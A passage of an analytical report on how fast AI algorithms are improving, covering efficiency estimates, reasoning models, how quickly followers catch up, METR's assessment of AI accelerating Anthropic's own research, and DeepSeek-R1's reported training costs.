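Experiments can avoid some of these problems, because researchers can train old and new designs under the same conditions. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers with and without the improvements of recent years. They also trained LSTMs, the networks that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the gains from individual improvements suggested that a modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient when measured, because some of the improvements overlapped.

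The advantage grew with scale. At a stricter accuracy target, which took more compute to reach, the gap between the two designs was 29-fold. Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the larger training runs of 2023 and added estimates for some improvements they hadn't tested:

| Source of the gain, 2012 to 2023 | Gain at about 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers | 352 times |
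| Balancing model size and training text better | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that help equally at any scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

The total gain equals 2.1-fold a year. Improvements that work equally well at any scale contributed only about 9% a year. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period was only about twentyfold. Between those two sizes, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the efficiency gain from better algorithms by about 2.3, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute got less than half the leader's gain.

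These large-scale figures are extrapolations. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves extend to more than 100,000 times the compute in those experiments. A small error in the curves' slopes would change these figures substantially.

If the pattern is right, efficiency can seem to improve without anyone inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers with the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over a simpler Transformer stays at twofold. The same models would therefore appear to show rapid algorithmic progress or none, depending on which baseline is used.

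It also means that compute and efficiency aren't fully independent sources of progress. If growth in compute slows, as it may later in the decade, measured efficiency gains will probably slow too, and frontier progress will slow more than the compute figures alone suggest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats these effects as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to the future.

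Better data may explain much of the remaining progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) combined seven public training recipes with seven public collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. In training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the oldest text with the newest made training 12 times as efficient, while replacing the oldest recipe with the newest made it 3.7 times as efficient. Both changes together gave about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han expect these estimates to miss improvements that matter mainly in large models, and they didn't test synthetic data or reinforcement learning.

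The main estimates therefore cover quite different things:

| Source | What it compares | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining of models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scores at the frontier, without distilled models | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extended to 2023's scale | 2.1 times | Sensitive to the slopes |
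| Scher | Cheapest model at each score, with distilled models | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 for the overall guess |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and text in small training runs | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 |

The range for Patel and Han covers only one standard deviation of measurement error, so it's narrower than a 95% interval. It also leaves out their doubts about whether the chosen recipes and text were typical of each year.

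Estimates of algorithmic progress have risen since 2024 largely because later ones include more kinds of improvement, especially those made after pretraining, so the increase isn't evidence of acceleration. The standard estimate in 2024 was threefold a year. New estimates of sixfold and up to 60-fold followed in 2025, and in February 2026 Epoch AI's best guess was tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four estimates from narrower methods and gets only 2.5-fold a year. To show that the rate had risen, researchers would have to apply one method to both an earlier and a later period.

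### Why reasoning models are hard to include

Nearly all these estimates count only the compute used in training. A reasoning model also uses a lot of compute for each answer, so it can match a model that used much more compute in training. Estimates that count only training compute treat that whole difference as the result of better algorithms.

Scher compares two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a 40-fold gain in training efficiency in a year. Yet the newer model costs more to use, because the price per token is about the same and it needs many more tokens for each answer. Part of the reduction in training compute was still real, because the two models performed about equally well before they were trained to follow instructions or reason.

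Whether such a trade saves compute overall depends on how much people use the model. Suppose an ordinary model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer, while an equally capable reasoning model takes 10²⁴ to train and 10¹⁵ per answer. The reasoning model saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training but uses an extra 9 × 10¹⁴ per answer, so ten billion answers use up the savings. A chatbot with a billion weekly users would give that many answers in a week if each user asked ten questions. A researcher running a few thousand benchmark questions would use up almost none of the savings.

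Epoch AI found that early reasoning models performed as well on some mathematics and science benchmarks as ordinary models trained with about ten times as much compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the improvement on some benchmarks as being as big as the Transformer. The gain was probably smaller across a wider range of tasks. If twelvefold growth in effective compute adds 14 ECI points, a tenfold gain should add about 13, but the ECI trend jumped by only about 5 points when reasoning models arrived.

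### How long a follower needs to catch up

Efficiency gains let a developer with little compute match a leader's model eventually. If the follower has *G* times less compute than the leader used, efficiency grows by a factor of *a* each year, and the follower's compute grows by a factor of *c*, the time needed in years is

*T* = ln *G* / (ln *a* + ln *c*).

This assumes that the follower starts with methods as good as the leader's and benefits fully from later improvements. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, some assumed rates give these times:

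| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Follower's compute stays fixed | Follower's compute quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 13 months |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 11 months |
| 10 times | 1 year | 7.5 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 5 months |

If efficiency triples yearly, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would take 2.1 years to match the leader if the follower's compute stays fixed, or 11 months if it quadruples yearly. Observed lags are shorter, at about four months for open-weight models and seven for Chinese ones. Even with its compute quadrupling yearly, the follower would need efficiency to grow 13-fold a year to catch up in seven months. Catching up in four months would require 250-fold growth a year, which is above the top of Scher's range.

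Followers must therefore have had some advantage that the threefold estimate leaves out. Distillation is the most likely one, since a fourfold saving from it would cut the wait from 11 months to 4.4. Some followers may also have had more than a tenth of the compute, or tuned their models more heavily to the benchmarks. Any of these can produce a short lag, so a short lag isn't evidence that algorithms at the frontier are improving faster than before.

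Scale-dependent gains have the opposite effect. If new methods help large training runs more than small ones, a follower with a tenth of the compute gets less than the full yearly improvement, so the times in the table are too short. The observed lags would then be even harder to explain by algorithmic progress alone.

### Old levels get cheaper while the frontier keeps its pace

Steady efficiency gains can bring many newcomers to a level that once took a leader's whole budget, without making the leaders advance any faster. Suppose a leader uses 100 units of compute in year 0, its compute quadruples each year, and efficiency triples each year for everyone:

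| Year | Compute needed to match the leader's year-0 model | Leader's compute | Leader's effective compute | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | |
| 1 | 33 | 400 | 1,200 | 12 times |
| 2 | 11 | 1,600 | 14,400 | 12 times |
| 3 | 3.7 | 6,400 | 172,800 | 12 times |

A firm with a steady 10 units of compute can match the year-0 model early in the third year, and firms with 4 units can match it by the end of that year. Several firms may do so within a few months of one another without doing anything unusual. Meanwhile, the leader's effective compute still grows twelvefold every year, so the frontier advances at the same pace as before.

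The newcomers' arrival shows that efficiency is improving, but the frontier's usual pace already includes that improvement. By the time the small firms match the year-0 model, the leader has made two more years of progress.

### Has the efficiency rate risen?

Frontier scores allow a rough before-and-after comparison. On the original scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, the speed-up around April 2024 took the frontier's yearly gain from 0.352 to 0.689. With their average *k*, those gains can be converted into growth in effective compute. Dividing by the growth in training compute, about fivefold a year throughout, leaves the part that efficiency would have had to supply:

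| | Before April 2024 | After April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Implied yearly growth in effective compute | 8 times | 60 times |
| Yearly growth in training compute | 5 times | 5 times |
| What remains for efficiency | 1.6 times | 12 times |

The exact figures depend on *k*. They rise from 1.2-fold to 6-fold with the Llama 2 value and from 4-fold to 62-fold with the Llama 3.1 value. The increase is large in every case, so something other than the size of training runs must have sped up. Besides better algorithms, the remainder includes the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer, any reinforcement-learning compute missing from the training estimates, and tuning to benchmarks.

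A test that holds compute fixed suggests that the improvement was uneven. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026. They estimated the highest accuracy that developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and checked whether newer models exceeded it. The old limit still held on four of six benchmarks, but it kept rising in mathematical reasoning. This is consistent with gains concentrated in the skills that reinforcement learning improves most. However, the limit could also hold on a benchmark because scores were already close to the maximum.

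There is no sign of a second acceleration among public models. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the ECI in September 2026, almost exactly on the trend since the first reasoning models. If training compute has kept growing at its old rate, the rate of efficiency gains hasn't risen since 2024. It could have risen if compute growth has slowed, and outsiders know too little about recent training runs to rule that out.

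### What faster algorithmic progress would look like

The most convincing evidence would be a faster decline in the compute needed to reach several capability levels at once. For example, the training compute needed to reach 130, 140 and 150 on the ECI might fall threefold a year at first, then sixfold a year at all three levels. It would be hard to explain that change by one inefficient early model or one well-distilled later model. Researchers would also have to count the compute models use to answer questions and separate distilled models from the rest, because changes in that compute or in distillation could produce the same pattern.

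They would also need more than a few months of data. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested their method for detecting acceleration on simulated scores. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the frontier's pace within two or three months, but on average it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none.

A single new method could also speed up progress if its advantage kept growing with scale. A method that halves the compute needed in every training run raises the frontier once but doesn't change its pace after that. If the saving instead doubled with each tenfold increase in compute, a leader whose compute quadruples every year would gain a further 50% or so in efficiency each year, on top of the usual threefold gain. A frontier rising 14 ECI points a year would then rise about 16.

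To identify such a method, a developer has to test it at several scales, because its gain in a small experiment may shrink or grow in a larger one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) names efficiency estimates at several scales as the data researchers most need to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. The leading developers are best placed to produce these estimates because they can afford the large experiments.

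## Checking whether AI is speeding up AI research

Developers use their own models to write code, set up experiments and analyse results, so each new model can shorten the work on the next one. Unlike the other possible drivers of acceleration, this feedback loop could strengthen itself. In its extreme form, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs its successor without human help, but the loop could speed up progress at the frontier long before that.

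### How the loop works and where it can stall

If one model makes research faster and later models add nothing more, the frontier moves to a higher rate and stays there. For the rate to keep rising, each generation has to speed up research by more than the next advance has become harder. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each one makes research 25% faster than the one before. The time each generation takes then depends on how much more research it needs than the last:

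| Extra research needed each time | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 months | 10.6 months | 9.3 months | 8.2 months |
| 25% | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 40% | 12 months | 13.4 months | 15.1 months | 16.9 months |

AI helps equally in all three rows, but progress accelerates only in the first. In the last row, progress at the frontier slows down even though research gets faster every time.

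Work that AI doesn't speed up can also stall the loop. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, a 100-hour project still takes 55 hours, and even instant coding would only cut it to 50. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments can produce nothing worth keeping.

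AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a rough rule for combining the two, which Kwa quotes:

research speed = (speed of researchers' work)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

With the same compute, researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of research.

Doubling the speed of research still wouldn't double the frontier's pace, because much of that pace comes from growth in compute. In the earlier example, effective compute would have to grow 144-fold a year instead of twelvefold for the pace to double. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, efficiency would have to grow 36-fold instead of threefold, which is 3.3 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency had been growing tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, it would have to grow 2.6 times as fast on the same scale.

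### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code counts, staff surveys and records of spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, according to the summary that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records and what employees said.

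KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and withheld a few items altogether. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where a redaction affected a conclusion, but not what had been removed. It acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

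METR reports one calculation that readers can partly follow. In it, the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

The headline finding is a broader judgement that also draws on the redacted evidence. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR hadn't expected a large speed-up, because research tends to get harder and progress has depended so much on growing compute.

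Much of the evidence for a lasting change comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. METR placed models like these on its timeline at the date when most Anthropic employees could use them. In the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic had earlier estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

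### How far the estimate can move

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This is an example of the problem of unequal steps, since all the recent models are near the top of the scale.

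The result varies less under other changes to the analysis. According to the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, METR tried different statistical methods, swapped benchmarks and left out certain models, and almost every version still gave roughly a doubling. The evidence that Anthropic's scores began rising faster is therefore fairly good, but the estimate of how much faster depends on a scale that nobody can fully verify.

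Toby Ord accepts the scores but interprets them differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump. After allowing for such a jump, Ord finds that Anthropic's pace rose only 1.4-fold. If Anthropic had been gaining 14 points a year, a 1.9-fold pace would bring about 27 points in the first year. On Ord's interpretation, about 20 of those points would be steady progress and 7 would be the jump, so the second year would bring only about 20.

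METR had only about a year of data after the change, but the unreleased models, which came after Mythos, made a lasting change look more plausible to METR than a single jump. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part that Anthropic left unredacted. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. That is a reason to give the figure some weight, but people who haven't seen the evidence can't use it to settle the argument. Ord's lower figure of 1.4 is also an acceleration.

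Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow in the starting period, 2023 to 2025, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. The AECI concentrates on verifiable tasks, where gains may be larger than in open-ended research. However, METR notes signs that some growth rates have recently risen further and that the AECI has sometimes understated what models can do in the real world. For instance, AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks haven't been rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

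### One company's speed-up and the frontier's

Anthropic's speed-up looked smaller when METR compared the company with other developers rather than with its own past, according to 80,000 Hours, which gives no figure. METR suggests that Anthropic may simply have been catching up, or that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests.

When a developer that was behind speeds up, part of the apparent acceleration can be catch-up. In an invented example, the frontier gains 14 points a year and Anthropic, some way behind, gains 10. Anthropic then speeds up to 19 points a year and moves into the lead. Its own pace is now 1.9 times what it was, but the frontier's is only about 1.4 times what it was, and the frontier's pace didn't rise until Anthropic passed the previous leader.

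If rivals had tuned their models more, by contrast, their scores would have risen faster than their real abilities, and the comparison would understate Anthropic's speed-up. Economist Karthik Tadepalli checked public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, and was convinced by it instead. But public data can't include the unreleased models that contribute most to the case for a lasting change.

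A single leading company can speed up the frontier, provided that its new pace exceeds the frontier's old pace and not just the company's own. METR's finding is also compatible with the steady public trend on the ECI and with the public-model results of Kinniment and colleagues. If Anthropic's unreleased models are as far ahead as METR's calculation implies, the public frontier should rise above its trend once Anthropic releases them or another developer matches them. If it stays on trend after that, the 1.9 figure probably measured something narrower than frontier capability.

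### How much of the speed-up AI explains

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. This doesn't fully answer Ord's objection, because one unusually large training run can produce a jump even if compute grows normally over the whole period.

METR judges that most of the present acceleration, about 80% on its subjective estimate, comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI is multiplying it by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). If the pace has risen to only 1.3 times the old one, the same 80% share means AI is multiplying it by about 1.2.

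AI's share of the acceleration has changed over time. Other causes probably played a large role when it began in late 2025. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR doubts that they explain why it has lasted. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed.

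The timing gives METR's explanation some support, since the scores bend around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. The researchers METR interviewed also described a plausible mechanism. They used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and with AI they could try far more. Early in 2026 Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research tasks from start to finish, but by August it did about a quarter, still under human supervision.

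Anthropic also tests each new model by having it try to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Because the task has an automatic score, it shows that AI has become much better at one useful kind of research engineering, but it gives little evidence of how well AI chooses which experiments to run. METR found that AI still mainly assists Anthropic's researchers, with early signs of more independent contributions.

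METR then looked for anything likely to stop the loop within 12 months. It considered limits on algorithmic progress, data, training compute and compute for experiments, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of these limits changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether the loop resembles the first or second row of the table above.

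### Staff estimates and counts of code

The most striking figure in METR's assessment comes from informal Slack polls of Anthropic's employees, who voted with emoji. In October 2026, those using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

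An earlier Anthropic survey, in March, produced a median estimate of a fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken strictly, this means Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI at all if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in one, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered a fourfold gain in that sense very unlikely.

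In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as much code per contributor per day into its software as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Kwa nevertheless uses the figure to estimate how much more research each person was doing. The simplest version assumes that researchers used to spend a share β of their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else. If code output rises by a factor *M*, total output rises by

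*U* = *M*^β.

With β at one half and *M* at 8, the gain is √8, or 2.83.

This formula assumes a middling answer to an important question, which is how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If it does so badly, researchers will spend the time AI saves them on thinking and planning. If it does so well, they will spend nearly all their time producing code. Economists describe the difference by an elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low in the first case and high in the second. Kwa shows that

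*M* = *g*^σ ÷ *U*^(σ − 1),

where *g* is how much faster a person writes code with AI. Observing an eightfold rise in code then pins down the other quantities for each σ:

| σ | Speed-up in writing code | Share of time now spent on code | Total gain per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
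| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The final column hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, coding must have sped up enormously to produce eight times as much code in the little time spent on it, which frees many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, people have moved towards coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same output. The results agree so closely partly because eight happens to be near *e*² (about 7.4), the value at which σ matters least.

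The estimate depends much more on how useful the extra code is. In METR's trial of early 2025, described below, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a given task when they could use AI. If the same holds at Anthropic, adjusting for the longer code reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. Kwa's more cautious model, in which AI helps less with the most important code, then gives a 1.8- to 2.1-fold gain. Staff may also be writing programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, or coding more because it has become more fun. Kwa's final estimate is a gain of about 2.5-fold, though Kwa stresses that others at METR disagree.

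Greenblatt's rule and the earlier arithmetic connect these figures to the frontier. The last two columns assume that faster research speeds up only algorithmic efficiency, while compute keeps growing fourfold a year:

| Speed-up of researchers' work | Speed-up of research | Frontier's pace, if efficiency grew 3-fold a year | Frontier's pace, if efficiency grew 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Kwa's estimate) | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
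| 4 times (March survey) | 2.1 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times (October polls) | 3.9 times | 2.3 times | 2.8 times |

A twelvefold gain for individuals is therefore more compatible with a twofold gain for the company than it first appears. It would still exceed METR's estimate, and it comes from emoji votes, which are unreliable evidence. Kwa's estimate is below 2 and closer to Ord's 1.4, but it covers only the spring, before Anthropic had its latest models, and doesn't account for AI's help outside coding. These calculations make some acceleration plausible, but the rule behind them is too uncertain to distinguish a 1.4-fold gain from a twofold one.

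### What controlled trials found

METR has also run experiments, which don't rely on people judging their own speed. In the first, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

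The result is a strong reason to distrust self-reports, including those from Anthropic. But it's a poor guide to research in late 2026 because the participants used much weaker models and many had little practice with them.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. This time, the ten who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The newly recruited programmers needed 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

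The sample had also become skewed, which probably hides some of the gain. More programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, which are the jobs that would show a large speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some participants found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while AI agents ran.

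METR thinks AI was probably helping these programmers more by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. Even a perfect trial of this design would miss the experiments that researchers try only because AI has made them easier, since it would measure how quickly people finish tasks they would have done anyway.

### Anthropic's August report and its response

Anthropic had committed to having stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's products.

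The private version of that report was less definite. METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

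METR (2026) also criticized the previous risk report, from February. METR said Anthropic's staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. More importantly for the loop, it said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded to the November assessment by saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go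 faster. Anthropic has since said in a share-offering filing that it has crossed its twofold threshold, citing its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

That admission makes it less likely that METR misread the data, although Anthropic and METR worked from many of the same records. Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, said after reading the assessment that he had been seriously wrong. This agreement doesn't resolve critics' objections to the redactions. Brinsa argues that the public received the conclusion without the evidence, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report.

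### Why the loop could leave newer developers further behind

If AI is now speeding up AI research, the developers with the best AI research assistants benefit first. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that leading companies have stronger unreleased models and can run them with vastly more compute than ordinary customers can. A newer developer with weaker models and fewer chips gets less help from AI and can test fewer of the ideas it produces.

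A leader that speeds up alone will pull away. Say a follower starts 7 points behind a frontier that has been gaining 14 points a year, so its lag is six months. The frontier then speeds up 1.9 times, to 26.6 points a year. Two years later the outcome depends on how much of the speed-up the follower shares:

| Follower's yearly gain | Gap after two years | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points, as before | 32.2 points | 14.5 months |
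| 19.6 points, 1.4 times as fast | 21 points | 9.5 months |
| 26.6 points, the same as the frontier | 7 points | 3.2 months |

In the middle row, the follower is improving 40% faster than before, and its releases would look more impressive than ever, yet it falls further behind in both points and months. In the last row, the gap in points stays the same and only the lag in months shrinks. The lag can therefore grow while progress really is accelerating, and it can shrink during an acceleration only if followers share most of the speed-up.

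Followers can share it in several ways. They can pay to use the leaders' released models in their own research, so the AI they use is behind the leaders' by the release delay rather than by the whole gap between their own models and the frontier. They can also copy the working methods that make AI useful in research, and McCandlish's worry about a roadmap suggests that Anthropic thinks those methods would help its rivals. But a follower using the same assistant needs compute to run it and to carry out experiments. If Greenblatt's rule holds between companies as well as within one, a developer with equally fast researchers and a tenth of the leader's compute does research at about a third of the leader's speed.

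No published data yet show that using AI to speed up AI research is widening the leading developers' lead. METR examined only Anthropic, and the measured lag of open-weight and Chinese models stayed roughly constant through mid-2026, though those measurements exclude the leaders' unreleased models. The most useful addition would be a comparable assessment of a newer developer, which could show whether its own pace has risen since late 2025 and how much of any rise depends on models it rents from the leading companies.

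## Judging a fast newcomer's release: DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

A strong release from a newer developer is evidence of acceleration only if it is more likely when the frontier is speeding up than when the frontier is advancing steadily. A release that had a 2% chance in either case would be surprising, but it shouldn't change a reader's opinion about acceleration.

Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a number:

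odds after the release = odds before × (chance of the release if the frontier is accelerating ÷ chance if it is steady).

### Two findings and how far they should move opinion

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the frontier is accelerating, then learns that a newcomer has come within five months of it. Followers often get this close whether or not the frontier is accelerating. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by four months on average. Suppose, for this reason, that the chance of a newcomer getting this close is 0.6 if the frontier is accelerating and 0.5 if it is steady. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, which raises the reader's belief in acceleration from 50% to about 55%. Even this increase may be too large, because if only the leader speeds up, its followers fall further behind.

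Suppose the newcomer's model scores well above the trend extrapolated from earlier frontier models and used a fraction of the leaders' compute. Copying can't easily explain this, because nobody had released a model that good. If we assume chances of 0.3 and 0.05, the ratio is 6.

| Finding | Chance if accelerating | Chance if steady | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
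| Within five months of the frontier | 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% | 23% |
| Well above the frontier line, on a fraction of the compute | 0.3 | 0.05 | 86% | 60% |

Readers can use their own numbers, but they would struggle to make the first finding strong evidence. A reader who kept the 0.6 would reach 86% only by assuming that newcomers get this close just 10% of the time when the frontier is steady, which is implausible given followers' actual record.

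The second finding is easier to get wrong, because it depends on a benchmark score and a compute figure that may both come from the developer. If people report such a result 10% of the time when it hasn't happened, the chance of hearing the report is 0.37 if progress is accelerating and 0.145 if it isn't. Belief in acceleration then rises to 72% instead of 86%.

How a reader hears about a newcomer also affects how strongly its success suggests acceleration. Suppose ten newcomers are trying, and each has a 30% chance of getting close to the frontier if the frontier is accelerating and a 20% chance if it isn't. For one developer picked in advance, success is 1.5 times as likely if the frontier is accelerating. But most readers learn only that some newcomer has succeeded, and the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 97% with acceleration and 89% without it, a ratio of less than 1.1.

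Several successes add up to strong evidence only if they are independent. Ten independent findings, each with a ratio of 1.2, would have a combined ratio of 6.2, as much as the second finding in the table. When newcomers read the same papers and train on the same company's outputs, their successes aren't independent, so the combined ratio is much closer to that of a single success.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the six-million-dollar figure

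DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models and five weeks after the full version of o1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) finds R1 broadly level with o1 on mathematics and science. DeepSeek let anyone download the model and, unusually for the time, showed users its reasoning. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview.

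The most widely repeated figure was the cost of training. DeepSeek put the cost of the base model at $5.576 million and the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1 at about $294,000, or $5.87 million in all. Many people compared this with the entire budgets of American developers. Mowshowitz likens this mistake to comparing what DeepSeek spent on apples with what OpenAI spent on food.

DeepSeek's base-model figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. Denain and Wu found that three other developers' total spending on research compute was 4.4 to 10.4 times the cost of final training. If DeepSeek's ratio was in that range, R1's $5.87 million corresponds to between $26 million and $61 million of research compute, before salaries. Taboga adds that DeepSeek reported most of its cost savings itself and that later analyses cast doubt on them.

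A fairer comparison is between individual training runs. The Stanford AI Index, which Taboga cites, estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B cost $170 million, about 30 times DeepSeek's figure for its base model. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's base model used a tenth of the compute that Llama 3 did. The remaining factor of three must come from differences in the price per unit of compute or in how people counted the costs.

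The compute comparison with o1 is shakier because the tenfold difference rests on Epoch AI's guess at o1's compute. Epoch AI also warns that many claims about R1's low cost are overstated. If training gets three times as efficient each year, a tenfold reduction in compute takes about two years, so R1 looks well ahead of that trend. But part of that may be because OpenAI and Meta weren't trying to use as little compute as possible. Epoch AI presents DeepSeek's methods as an example of the usual threefold yearly improvement.

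R1 also came out when reinforcement learning still needed little compute. By DeepSeek's own figures, it made up only 5% of the training cost, and developers have since scaled it up enormously. A firm with little compute could therefore compete in reinforcement learning in early 2025, but that was unlikely to last.

### What investors and commentators made of R1

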